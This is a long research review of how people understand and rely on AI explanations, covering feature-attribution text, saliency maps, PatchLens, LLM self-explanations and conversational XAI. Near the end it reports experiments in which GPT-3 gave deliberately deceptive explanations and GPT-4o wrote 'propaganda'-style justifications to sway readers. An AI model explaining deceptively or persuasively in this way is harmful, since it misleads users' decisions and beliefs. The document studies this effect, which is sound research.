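One invented patient was a 65-year-old smoker with indigestion, loss of appetite and difficulty swallowing. QCancer calculated her risk as 31.9%. Without the difficulty swallowing, it would have been 1.1%, so that feature's score is 30.8 points. The text explanation, which was descriptive rather than narrative, gave this as an increase of 30.793% "relative to no difficulty swallowing", followed by a similar line for each of five other features.

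The six scores for this patient add up to 108 points, more than three times her predicted risk, because each factor matters more when the others are present. So the scores are not shares of the risk, though they are easy to misread that way.

After each case, participants turned to a new page and chose the best definition of a feature's percentage from four options, so guessing would give 25%. One wrong option defined the percentage as the portion of the risk associated with the feature. The previous page had explained the correct meaning, so this was close to a memory test.

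Only the medical students did reliably better than guessing, and only with Occlusion-1, where their odds of a right answer correspond to an accuracy of about 39% (95% interval 28% to 52%). The public scored around chance with both methods. Neither group did significantly better with Occlusion-1 than with SHAP, although the intervals are wide enough to allow a moderate difference.

Yet most people could find the feature with the largest score. In at least three of four cases, 72% of the public sample and 86% of the medical students named it correctly. A comprehension test limited to identifying the most important feature would have made these explanations look successful.

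Members of the public also felt that they understood the text better than the chart. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated their understanding at 6.55 for the Occlusion-1 text and 5.49 for the chart of the same scores, an estimated difference of 1.06 points (interval 0.19 to 1.94). The medical students' ratings showed no clear difference (−0.09, interval −0.97 to 0.79).

We can't tell whether the text improved anyone's actual understanding. Rago and colleagues combined the chart and text versions when they scored the definitions, because they considered the format irrelevant to that question. But the format may have mattered, since every line of the text repeated the comparison with the baseline in words, which could have helped people remember what the percentage meant.

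### Doing a task without understanding the system

Another way to score an explanation is to see whether people perform better with it. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do*, 213 participants adjusted the settings of a virtual machine to soft-boil six eggs, with up to five attempts at each. An optimisation program recommended settings, with or without an explanation in the form of a bar chart, a list of rules or a short text written by GPT-4.

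People succeeded more often and in fewer attempts with any of the explanations. They also rated their comprehension and confidence higher, and did not find the task more demanding. The three formats had similar effects.

The improvement in performance is useful, but it doesn't measure comprehension. The text listed which settings to leave alone and which to fine-tune, and within what range, and someone could follow these instructions without knowing why they worked. The text was also a set of instructions rather than a story, so the similarity between formats doesn't show how a narrative would have done.

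### Experimenting on a language model instead of reading about it

None of these experiments involved a language model's activations. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) is a website that lets non-experts explore such activations for themselves, without a narrative. It displays a grid for each prompt, with a row for every token and a column for every layer. It uses the logit lens to fill each cell with the token that best matches the activation there.

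Users can also drag a cell from one prompt's grid to the other's, which inserts that activation into the other prompt. This is called activation patching. In one example, the model completes a sentence about which city the Colosseum is in. Inserting an activation from a matching sentence about the Eiffel Tower changes the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris". The user learns that this activation can change the answer, which they couldn't learn from the words in the grid alone.

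Before building the website, Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop with 13 philosophy graduate students who had no background in machine-learning research. The students used the logit lens through a document containing computer code. Ten completed the exercise, and nine of them found signs of potentially interesting behaviour. One student wrote a list of male and female pairs that ended with "pilot". Several middle layers ranked "steward" highly before the model predicted "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student wasn't sure how to draw a general conclusion from this.

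Most of the students said they understood better how language models generate text. But those who had been most confident beforehand became less confident that they could explain it. One reported understanding "a lot less about how LLMs work". Lincroft and colleagues interpret this as a more realistic view of what the students knew. That fits the illusion of explanatory depth, though the workshop had no knowledge test to confirm it.

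### What PatchLens users learned

The main study had 61 participants with no formal background in AI. Thirty-two followed a guided tutorial in PatchLens, and 29 used Transformer Explainer, an interactive diagram of how a language model is built. Both groups then answered 13 multiple-choice questions, including one about what a model produces when it explains its own earlier answer. The correct choice was that the explanation is newly generated text, not a record of the model's internal steps.

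| | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Median mental demand (0 to 10) | 7 | 8 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |

The knowledge test was inconclusive. PatchLens users scored 1.22 points lower than Transformer Explainer users, with an interval from 2.78 lower to 0.34 higher. That interval allows for a sizeable advantage for Transformer Explainer, but at most a very small one for PatchLens. One question relied on the word "weights", which only Transformer Explainer taught. Without that question, the gap was 0.91 points out of 12. Both groups did much better than the 3.25 points expected from guessing, but nobody took the test beforehand, so we don't know how much they learned from either tool.

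PatchLens users scored lower but rated their understanding slightly higher. The difference in ratings was well within the margin of error, but this is another case where self-ratings would not have revealed a possible disadvantage.

The test may also not have measured what PatchLens teaches best. To be fair to both groups, Lincroft and colleagues asked only about things that either tool could teach. Participants did not have to predict what would happen after a patch, a skill PatchLens users had practised. The questions were also about language models in general, while a narrative explanation is usually about one output.

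The difference in mental demand is more reliable because its interval excludes zero. PatchLens users more often reported trouble with the controls (34% compared with 10%), and Transformer Explainer users more often complained about jargon or missing background knowledge (45% compared with 9%). These percentages come from short written comments, and the two people who classified them often disagreed at first.

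The clearest result is that PatchLens users wrote 78 prompts from scratch, while Transformer Explainer users wrote one. Both tools accept any text, but each unit of the PatchLens tutorial suggests that users try a prompt of their own, which probably explains much of the difference. Many of the new prompts copied the tutorial's patterns. After an example about a favourite colour, one person wrote "Earlier I told you my favorite kind of pet" to see whether the model could complete the sentence. This is a simple test of a belief about the model, and someone who only reads a narrative cannot run one.

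## Studies of readers' mental models

People who read an explanation form beliefs about the model even if they can't experiment on it. Researchers can test these beliefs by asking readers to predict the model's output, or they can ask readers what they took the explanation to mean. The older prediction experiments used heatmaps or charts without prose, so they show how much people can learn from that evidence alone.

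### Predicting an image classifier from heatmaps

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) recruited 64 people with technical backgrounds for *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. Participants predicted whether a neural network would detect a cat, or in other rounds a horse, in a new photograph. For each new photograph, they saw the network's results on 12 similar ones: six in which it had correctly found the animal, three in which it had missed it, and three in which it had detected an animal that wasn't there.

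Half the participants also saw a saliency map for each of the 12 examples. Nobody saw one for the new photograph, so the maps couldn't reveal the answer. People with saliency maps predicted the network's output correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people without them (p = 0.045).

That is a small gain, and both scores are worse than they look. The network reported the animal in ten of the 14 test photographs (six correct detections and four false alarms) and missed it in the other four, so answering "yes" every time would have scored 71%. People with saliency maps had a balanced accuracy of only about 56%, compared with 50% for guessing.

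Participants overestimated the network's accuracy, expecting it to be right in 67% of cases when it was right in only 43%. Across all groups, they predicted 79% of its correct detections, 47% of its false alarms and 37% of its misses. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that they didn't design the study to compare these categories. But if the pattern is real, participants were worse at predicting the network's errors, which is where an explanation would be most useful.

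The maps had a much larger effect on what people believed about the network. When participants named features they thought it was sensitive to, 84% of the answers from people with maps were things a heatmap could highlight, such as ears or legs, compared with 55% from people without maps, who more often mentioned the background or the colours. The beliefs of people with maps may be partly wrong, because a heatmap can't show that the brightness or contrast of the whole picture mattered. When the network misses an animal, the heatmap shows very little, since it can't highlight evidence the network failed to find.

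### Predicting a price model from LIME and SHAP charts

Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023), in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, tested 46 people with experience in machine learning or data science. The study's model used five features to classify Boston apartments as low, medium or high priced. Participants saw either LIME or SHAP charts with the features labelled F1 to F5. In a trial run with the real names, people had relied on what they already thought about factors such as crime rates instead of reading the charts.

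Participants first studied explanations of the model's output for three apartments, one from each price class. They then predicted its output for two new apartments, both of which the model had misclassified. After seeing explanations of further examples, including counterfactual examples and some of the model's other mistakes, they predicted its output for the same two apartments again.

| Chart | Correct predictions at first | Correct after further examples |
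|---|---|---|
| LIME (24 people) | 20 of 48 (42%) | 31 of 48 (65%) |
| SHAP (22 people) | 15 of 44 (34%) | 23 of 44 (52%) |

With the SHAP charts, these fairly expert readers at first scored about 33%, the level expected from guessing among three classes, although some of them answered "I do not know" instead of guessing. The further examples seem to have helped a lot. This makes sense, because they came from close to the points where the model switches from one class to another, and a chart for a clear case doesn't show where those points are. But participants were also answering the same questions for the second time, and no group worked without explanations, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from practice, or whether the charts were any better than no explanation.

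Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. In an earlier task, Jalali and colleagues asked 20 of them which of two apartments had been harder to answer questions about. Fifteen said the first, but none of those 15 had answered the questions about the second correctly.

Prose could prevent one common mistake. The SHAP charts adjusted their scale to each apartment, so a feature could have a long bar even when its effect was tiny, and some participants took long bars to mean large effects. A sentence stating that all the effects were small would remove the ambiguity. But a narrative needs the real feature names, which had led people in the trial run to answer from general knowledge.

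### Explanations that almost contain the answer

A study from May 2025 reports much higher scores. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, built a text classifier, ECO-Concept, that learns 20 concepts during training. Each concept picks out related passages, such as remarks about a beer's taste. A language model tries to summarise each concept in at most ten words and then find it in new texts, and the training favours concepts for which this works. The classifier then calculates a score for each class:

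score = Σ (weight of the concept for that class × total strength of the concept in the text)

Sun and colleagues had 24 people, recruited through Prolific, classify beer reviews as positive or negative and sort news articles by topic. The participants then saw an explanation from one of four methods and predicted the model's output.

| Explanation | Beer reviews: accuracy | Beer reviews: confidence (1 to 5) | News: accuracy | News: confidence (1 to 5) |
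|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.808 | 4.52 | 0.708 | 4.44 |
| Concept-Shap | 0.833 | 4.22 | 0.783 | 3.80 |
| ProtoTEx | 0.950 | 4.28 | 0.783 | 4.23 |
| Cockatiel | 0.967 | 4.13 | 0.833 | 4.50 |
| ECO-Concept | 0.983 | 4.45 | 0.867 | 4.55 |

These results don't show that people could predict the model's output on a new text, because each explanation was for the very text whose output they had to predict. The explanation also showed how much each concept contributed to the possible classes. ECO-Concept outputs the class with the largest sum of contributions, so a reader who can see which class the contributions favour has almost been told the answer.

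The scores without explanations don't measure knowledge of the model either. Sun and colleagues chose texts on which the models were right 80% to 90% of the time, so anyone who can tell a good beer review from a bad one will usually agree with the model. The experiment does show that people could read ECO-Concept's explanations correctly and found some of the other methods' explanations harder to use. The explanations are also lists of concepts with highlighted passages rather than narratives.

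### Predicting a language model after reading its prose

The best recent test with new questions uses a different kind of prose, a language model's justifications of its own answers, which are not generated from feature scores or activations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed people a yes-or-no question and the answer from a "robot", which was GPT-4. Participants then predicted the robot's answer to a changed version of the question. For example, "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might become a question about a sports car. The instructions told participants to predict the robot's answer, not give their own.

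The study's 28 participants made some predictions without GPT-4's explanation of its first answer and some with it. With the explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% and their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Hong and Roth conclude that the explanations help people, but a gain of two percentage points in such a small group is weak evidence. The rise in confidence is much larger and seems out of proportion to what people had learned.

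Hong and Roth also had two language models make the predictions. With explanations, the weaker model's accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15. These gains may differ from the human results partly because of the scoring, since the models could decline to answer. On one set of questions, the weaker model scored 40.5% without explanations, which is below chance and suggests that declined answers counted as wrong. Even so, these results offer little evidence that a language model's gain is a good estimate of a person's.

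A fluent explanation may also raise readers' confidence because they don't notice its errors. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) offers a useful design for studying this. In the study, 29 participants predicted an AI agent's next move, first without and then with generated explanations, and reported whether each explanation contained a hallucination. The researchers can then examine predictions separately for explanations that participants suspected of containing hallucinations and explanations that actually contained them.

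There seems to be no published experiment in which non-experts read a narrative generated from feature scores or activations and then predict the model's output for new cases. A question in Martens and colleagues' test comes closest. It asked how changing two features would affect a credit decision, but people could often answer it from everyday knowledge. In the studies of texts about activations, language models made the predictions. So we don't know whether narrative explanations improve lay readers' predictions, and the results from heatmaps, charts and self-explanations give no reason to expect a large improvement.

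### What people read into highlighted words

Poor predictions don't show where a reader's mental model went wrong. People may misread the evidence itself, even when the display is simple. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* with 50 people on Mechanical Turk. Each participant saw 150 short review sentences, with words shaded a deeper red the more important they were to an AI that judges sentiment. Participants rated one word in each sentence from 1 to 7 for how important they thought it was to the model.

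The colours were random. This is what makes the experiment informative, because someone who reads only the colours will on average give long words and short words the same ratings. Schuff and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the 7,500 ratings, after removing a few outliers. In simplified form, it is

perceived importance = f₁(colour) + f₂(word length) + f₃(sentence length) + … + person + sentence

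Each curve f shows how ratings change with one factor. The last two terms allow for people who give high ratings to everything and for unusual sentences. If only the colour mattered to readers, every curve except f₁ would be flat.

Colour had by far the largest effect on ratings, so people mostly understood the display. But ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. They were lower in long sentences and higher for words with strongly positive or negative meanings.

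The word-length effect is probably visual, since a longer word gets a larger patch of colour. The effect of emotional words suggests that people confused what influenced the model with what would influence them. One participant saw the correct colouring but overruled it, giving a full stop a 3 "even though the AI coded it as red color", because they didn't see why a full stop would be important.

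The word-length effect is the best established of these effects. Schuff and colleagues found it again with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and with 60 people who saw scores from a real attribution method. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) also reports it, for both random and SHAP scores on Wikipedia text. The effect of emotional words was significant only in the first experiment.

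When Schuff and colleagues replaced the colours with bars of equal width, the word-length effect disappeared, but most of the other effects remained. A sentence such as "the word 'Don' had a small effect" also gives each word equal space, so it might work as well as a bar, though none of these experiments tested this. It wouldn't help the person who overruled the full stop, because that problem had nothing to do with the display.

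### Filling in the missing parts

Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, offer a theory of how such misreadings arise. They argue that people understand an AI model in the way they understand other people, by asking what it perceived and how it interpreted that. In their example, a self-driving car crashes into a wall. A full explanation has four parts:

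| Part | In the example |
|---|---|
| What influenced the car's interpretation | Debris covered the camera as the car passed a 20 km/h sign |
| The interpretation | The car took the sign to mean 50 km/h |
| A cause that had nothing to do with the interpretation | A hidden bump threw the car off the road |
| A contrast | With a clean camera, the car would have read the sign correctly |

Jacovi and colleagues argue that if an explanation leaves out one of these parts, readers will supply it themselves, often by imagining what they would have thought in the model's place. Readers may guess wrong, and they will find out only if the model's later behavior contradicts the guess.

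A feature attribution identifies the input that influenced the model, but not how the model interpreted it. For text, it often lacks a clear contrast too, so readers have to fill in both.

Jacovi and colleagues draw on psychological research about how people explain behaviour, but they present an argument, not an experiment. Their argument fits the comment about the full stop fairly well, but their definition of success is more questionable. They count an explanation as successful if the reader's mental model is coherent, meaning that nothing the reader observes about the AI model contradicts it. A reader with a false belief who never looks at another case would pass this test. Jacovi and colleagues partly address this by recommending that people explore further cases interactively, which a paragraph of prose doesn't allow.

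### One highlighted word

Jacovi and colleagues illustrate the problem with the review "Best Mexican I've ever had!", which a model classifies as positive. Suppose the explanation highlights "Mexican". A natural reaction is to conclude that the model has learned to like Mexican food. But other beliefs fit the highlight equally well, and they lead to different predictions when someone changes the word:

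| What the reader believes | "Best Indian I've ever had!" | "Best fish I've ever had!" |
|---|---|---|
| The model favours Mexican food | Less positive | Less positive |
| The model favours any national cuisine | About the same | Less positive |
| The model favours any mention of food | About the same | About the same |

If the highlight comes from a SHAP score, it supports only the claim that the word "Mexican" moved the output for this review towards "positive", compared with the expected output when that word is unknown. To choose between the three beliefs, someone has to run the model on the changed reviews.

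Prose could make this clear. A careful explanation might read: "The word 'Mexican' made a positive rating more likely. We have not checked whether another cuisine would have had the same effect." But a generator that has to write a convincing story is more likely to produce something like "The model recognised the reviewer's enthusiasm for Mexican food". This presents one of the three beliefs as if it had been checked, so the reader can't tell that it wasn't.

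### Does prose repair the misreading?

Qu, Guo and Wang (2025) report the closest test of this in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* They trained a simple classifier to tell genuine reviews of Chicago hotels from fake ones and found that the word "Chicago" was strong evidence of a fake. They gave language models a list of 30 such words and asked what patterns might explain them. One answer was that deceptive reviews often use "prominent place or brand names".

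Eight people familiar with hotel reviews then judged whether eight reviews were genuine, using the classifier's prediction and highlighted words. They did this first with the highlights alone and later with a sentence about the pattern behind each word. Afterwards, the researchers interviewed them.

All eight participants said that the highlights alone confused them. They made up reasons for the highlighted words rather than ignoring them, and the reasons differed from person to person. This supports Jacovi and colleagues' claim that readers fill in what is missing. With the added sentences, all eight started to reason about patterns instead of single words. Seven accepted some patterns and rejected others, depending on whether the patterns matched their own ideas about fake reviews.

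So the prose replaced the reasons people had made up, but not necessarily with correct beliefs about the classifier. The classifier gives each word a weight and adds the weights up. It can learn that "Chicago" suggests a fake, but it has no category for place names. A reader who believes that it looks for place names will expect it to treat "Houston" the same way, but a classifier trained only on reviews of Chicago hotels has had little chance to learn a weight for that word.

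Qu and colleagues' own results support this. Their classifier was 74% accurate when they tested it on hotels in three other cities. Accuracy rose to 78% when they added measures of the conjectured patterns to its inputs, which suggests that the original classifier hadn't fully captured those patterns. The sentences seem to be partly true of fake reviews, but less true of the model the readers were trying to understand.

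Qu and colleagues treat the sentences as hypotheses about the data and warn that they may not be faithful to the model. They also report that, in a separate study with 220 people, participants who had seen the patterns were better at spotting fake reviews without the classifier's help than those who had seen only the words. That result is useful, but it measures what people learned about reviews. Participants in the interview study didn't have to predict the classifier's output, so that study can't show whether the prose improved or damaged their mental models of it.

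A direct test could use the restaurant review. One group would see only the highlight, a second would also get the careful text, and a third would get the story about enthusiasm for Mexican food. All three would then predict the model's rating of the Indian and fish versions and rate their confidence. If prose can correct this misreading, the second group should be less sure of predictions that the highlight doesn't support.

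### What prose may add

A prose explanation can also give a model's interpretation of an input without identifying what in the input led to it, as Jacovi and colleagues point out. If the explanation for a picture of a cat is "because it has whiskers," readers will assume that the model responded to the cat's whiskers, when it may have mistaken blades of grass for whiskers. Similarly, the word "rabbit" in a verbalizer's text may correctly describe an activation without identifying the part of the prompt that led to it.

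The narratives about the loan applicant and the house prices also went beyond their evidence. Researchers could find out whether such wording misleads readers by asking them simple questions:

| What readers might wrongly infer | Wording that might suggest it | A question that would reveal it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | The loan amount gives the model an "initial financial concern" | Does the model worry about losing money? | Partly tested |
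| Sequence | The model "starts by looking at" the loan amount | Does the model consider the loan amount before her age? | Conjecture |
| Cause in the world | A house is cheaper "because" it has less living space | Would an extension raise the sale price? | Conjecture |

The evidence on intention comes from a 2021 experiment by Ehsan and colleagues. Jacovi and colleagues report that both computer-science students and non-experts in the experiment treated an AI system as having a human-like mind after reading its explanations, especially when those were in natural language. This shows that prose can change how people think of a system, but not that they then predict it less accurately. Someone might talk about a model's "concerns" as loosely as people say a car doesn't want to start.

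Researchers could easily test the effect of causal wording by giving one group a narrative with the word "because" and another group the same narrative without it, then asking both whether an extension would pay for itself.

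## Experiments on decisions and reliance

People often read an explanation because they have to decide something, such as whether to approve a loan. If it gives them a better idea of how the model works, they should get better at noticing when its prediction is wrong. Martens and colleagues found that stories about SHAP scores didn't change how often people's credit decisions matched the model's, but the question they asked participants had no right answer. Other researchers have used cases with known outcomes so they could count people's mistakes.

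### Predictions with and without a narrative

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of narrative text. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and recruited 320 people through Prolific. Half the participants judged whether a person in US census data earned more than $108,000 a year, and the other half whether a pupil had passed a course. For each of 20 cases, all participants saw a table of facts and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right about 67% to 76% of the time, depending on the task and the prompt.

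A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The rest also saw an explanation that GPT-4o had written in one of three styles. The neutral prompt asked why it had made this prediction, the mildly persuasive prompt asked for "a persuasive style", and the extreme prompt asked for "a propaganda and logical fallacies style". In one case about a 28-year-old manager, the neutral explanation said that executive jobs typically pay well, while the extreme one described her as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph".

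The text appeared word by word, and participants could answer only once it was complete. They then rated their confidence and learned whether they had been right.

Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.44), although Marusich and colleagues had expected it to fall as the texts became more persuasive. The type of explanation accounted for only about 1% of the differences in accuracy between people on the same task. The explanations also had no clear effect on how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

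People did follow the prediction more often with a neutral explanation than with none (p = 0.03). The mildly persuasive texts had a similar effect, but it narrowly missed statistical significance. The extreme ones had less effect, perhaps because people found the propaganda unconvincing.

In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues separated GPT-4o's right and wrong predictions. Every group followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, so people had some ability to spot mistakes. But much of the extra reliance in the groups with explanations came from cases where GPT-4o was wrong. With the prediction alone, 30% of people were more accurate than GPT-4o, compared with 31% with neutral text, 23% with mildly persuasive text and 24% with extreme text. These differences weren't significant.

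This experiment tests the form of the text rather than evidence about a model's internals. GPT-4o made each prediction and then wrote reasons for it, and nobody extracted feature scores or activations to check whether those reasons had affected the prediction. A narrative based on such evidence might help a reader notice a mistake that GPT-4o's own account obscures. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of storytelling, because the neutral text about the manager is a numbered list of factors.

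GPT-4o is also an old model. Marusich and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and found a similar pattern of persuasive language across the three styles, but didn't show those texts to participants.

### How reliance can rise while accuracy stays flat

People can follow a fairly accurate model more often without making better decisions. In an invented example, someone makes 100 yes-or-no decisions with a model that is right in 70 of them.

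| | Prediction alone | With a narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the model when it is right (70 cases) | 60 | 64 |
| Follows the model when it is wrong (30 cases) | 12 | 16 |
| Follows the model in total | 72 | 80 |
| Correct decisions | 60 + 18 = 78 | 64 + 14 = 78 |

With the narrative, the reader follows four more right predictions and four more wrong ones, so the gains and losses cancel out. In general,

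change in accuracy = a × (rise in reliance when the model is right) − (1 − a) × (rise in reliance when it is wrong)

where a is the model's accuracy.

Suppose instead that the narrative raises both kinds of reliance by 5 percentage points. With a = 0.7, accuracy rises by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points, a gain small enough to miss easily in an experiment. The reader has become no better at telling right predictions from wrong ones, and accuracy rises only because the reader more often follows a model that is usually right.

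### Asking a chatbot about a loan model

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) studied explanations based on evidence about a model. Its 306 participants judged ten loan applications. They first decided on their own, then saw the prediction of a model with 70% accuracy and could change their decisions.

One group saw only the prediction. The others could also look at SHAP scores, a counterfactual explanation, the path through a decision tree, the general effect of any one feature, and the model's output for a modified application. They did this in one of four ways:

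- a dashboard with a tab for each method
- a scripted chat in which they chose questions from a menu
- a similar chat that also compared the explanations with the features people had relied on in their initial decision
- a free conversation with GPT-4, which ran the methods and put the results into words

Of these, the conversation with GPT-4 is most like the generated text in the rest of this report, but participants could ask for what they wanted instead of reading a single narrative.

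He and colleagues report how often people agreed with the model and how often they were correct, but not how often they agreed when the model was wrong. We can work this out if we assume that the model was right on seven of the ten applications. Agreement and accuracy both include the right predictions that people followed. Subtracting one from the other leaves only decisions on wrong predictions, so

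agreement when wrong = (agreement − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6

For people who saw only the prediction, this is (0.74 − 0.62 + 0.3) / 0.6 = 0.70. The table's two middle columns were calculated this way, and the other columns are He and colleagues' own figures.

| Explanations | Agreed overall | Agreed when model was right | Agreed when model was wrong | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 76% | 70% | 62% |
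| Dashboard | 86% | 86% | 85% | 65% |
| Scripted chat | 89% | 90% | 87% | 67% |
| Scripted chat with comparison | 85% | 85% | 85% | 64% |
| Conversation with GPT-4 | 89% | 87% | 93% | 63% |

All four kinds of explanation made people agree with the model significantly more often, but accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.059). People who talked to GPT-4 overruled the model in only about 11 of every 100 decisions, and the model had been right in about nine of those 11. Their accuracy would have been higher, at 70%, if they had always followed the model.

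Explanations made people more likely to abandon a correct initial answer when the model then gave the wrong one. People without explanations kept their correct answer 57% of the time, compared with 29% for those with the dashboard and 11% for those with GPT-4. Each of these rates differs significantly from the other two.

If the model was wrong on only three applications, each person contributes at most three cases to these figures, and the results may depend on those particular applications. He and colleagues also added the GPT-4 group after preregistering the experiment. But skimming probably doesn't explain the results, because people in this group spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 minutes for those without explanations.

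He and colleagues also measured understanding by asking participants to name the three features that had most influenced their decision and comparing these with the SHAP ranking. The GPT-4 group matched the ranking significantly less well than the other groups with explanations. This is only an imperfect test of what people knew about the model, because someone who knew that it relied on credit history but disagreed with it would also score badly. Still, people in the GPT-4 group agreed with nearly all the model's predictions, even though they seem not to have adopted its reasons.

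He et al. suspect an illusion of explanatory depth. Participants with the dashboard or a scripted chat rated the model as more understandable and predictable than people without explanations did, which fits this idea but doesn't establish it. The dashboard also led to a lot of misplaced agreement, so conversational text can't be the only cause.

### Text and heatmaps for clinicians

People who know the subject might be harder to mislead. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested 85 doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each of them judged 80 X-rays with advice from a model that was right 70% of the time. The advice came with no explanation for 20 of the X-rays, a heatmap for another 20, a text explanation for another 20, and both a heatmap and text for the rest.

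The same model produced both the advice and the text. Its language-generating component received the predicted finding and the network's representation of the image, so it had access to the model's internals. But the researchers had trained this component on sentences from real radiology reports, which taught it to write what a radiologist would write about such a finding. This training does not ensure that the text matches how the model reached its prediction.

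Across all the X-rays, accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the advice was wrong, clinicians with text alone were 6.2 points less accurate than those with heatmaps and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. Overall, clinicians agreed with the model 67.3% of the time with text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

Three expert radiologists rated how much of each explanation was medically correct. Explanations with high ratings were helpful when the model's advice was right but harmful when it was wrong. When the advice was wrong but the explanation had a relatively high rating, people were 10.1% more likely to agree with the model than without an explanation. In one example, the model wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and highly rated explanations led clinicians to agree. A clumsy explanation of a wrong prediction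 can help people notice the mistake. Developers may remove that warning if they make the text more accurate about medicine in general without making it more faithful to the model.

When the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice, meaning a good explanation of correct advice or a poor explanation of wrong advice, clinicians were 6.3 points more accurate with both the text and a heatmap than with no explanation. But clinicians can't know in advance which cases these are, and the combination had no significant advantage across all the X-rays.

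Clinicians still liked the text best, giving it an average rank of 1.85 out of four, while heatmaps came last at 3.11. They also thought the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the model with text, although both used the same classifier and were equally accurate by design. As with the trust ratings in opinion surveys, a favourable impression of the model did not show that people could use it well.

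### When the text supports a wrong answer

In the X-ray experiment, clinicians had to rely on their own training to catch a mistake. The task in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) was easier because participants were given all the information they needed to check the AI's answer. The 136 participants read a short passage, a question about it and an AI's answer, then judged whether the answer was correct. One question asked which title Genghis Khan received after his death. The AI answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty", but the passage gave the title as Khagan.

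Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones, usually with an explanation that supported the answer. Some saw words highlighted by either integrated gradients or conservative LRP, two attribution methods that calculated each word's effect on the answer of BERT, an older language model. Others saw words that people had highlighted, or just the answer highlighted in the passage. In a separate set of questions, the explanations were texts written by people or ChatGPT, or sentences taken or paraphrased from the passage. Pafla and colleagues told everyone that all the explanations came from an AI.

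ChatGPT received the passage, the question and the answer, and was told to explain why the answer was correct. It had no information about BERT's internals, so it argued for the answer rather than explaining how BERT had reached it.

| Questions | Explanation | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Set with highlights | None | 79% |
| | Integrated gradients | 81% |
| | Conservative LRP | 73% |
| | Human highlights | 72% |
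| | Answer only | 72% |
| Set with text | None | 73% |
| | Human text | 77% |
| | ChatGPT text | 68% |
| | Sentences from the passage | 68% |

None of the explanations significantly improved people's judgements compared with having no explanation. Most conditions had only 15 participants, and Pafla and colleagues acknowledge that the study was too small to detect or rule out modest effects. The 5-point drop with ChatGPT's text, for example, could easily be due to chance.

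Across all conditions, people accepted 95% of the AI's right answers but caught only 52% of its wrong ones, although they could have checked every answer against the passage. People rated the highlights from integrated gradients least helpful, yet those who saw them scored highest. Pafla and colleagues speculate that unhelpful highlights made people read more carefully. People who trusted the AI more made worse judgements (a correlation of −0.38), but the design partly guarantees this, because the AI was wrong half the time and trusting it led to errors.

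Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) used a larger sample to measure how much more a wrong answer influences people when it comes with an argument. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, they asked 589 people to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). Participants then saw an AI's verdict on each headline and could revise their rating. Half the participants saw only the verdict, while the rest also saw an explanation that GPT-3 had generated by completing a sentence such as "This is TRUE because...". About half the verdicts were deliberately wrong.

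An earlier version of the paper, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues' *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), reports large estimated effects. A wrong label raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and a wrong explanation raised it by another 0.32. A wrong label lowered belief in true headlines by 1.72 points, and a wrong explanation lowered it by another 0.72. Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, although the researchers hadn't preregistered that comparison.

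Participants believed false headlines less when the explanation didn't logically support the label. But people who said they knew more about a topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation.

The earlier version also covers trivia questions, and one of its examples has its labels reversed. It labels the statement that a plane's black box is black as true, and the correct explanation, that the box is orange, as deceptive. The published paper reports only on the people who rated headlines.

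We can't apply these numbers directly to narratives about a model. GPT-3's explanations contained apparent facts about the news, and someone who can't check those facts may reasonably take them into account. A SHAP score describes only the model, but generated narratives often add claims about the world, such as that a student's poor health may affect their concentration. If the model's prediction is wrong, such a claim could make the prediction more convincing without explaining how the model reached it.

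### Understanding without the knowledge to overrule

Decisions may be a poor test of understanding, because a reader can understand a model perfectly and still not know when it is wrong. Suppose a loan officer reads an accurate account of why the model gave a 22-year-old a good rating. She knows that the model treated the applicant's age as a point in favour, and could predict how it would rate a similar applicant, but she still doesn't know whether this applicant will repay the loan. Following the model may be her best option, and if it turns out to be wrong, her mistake doesn't show that she misunderstood it.

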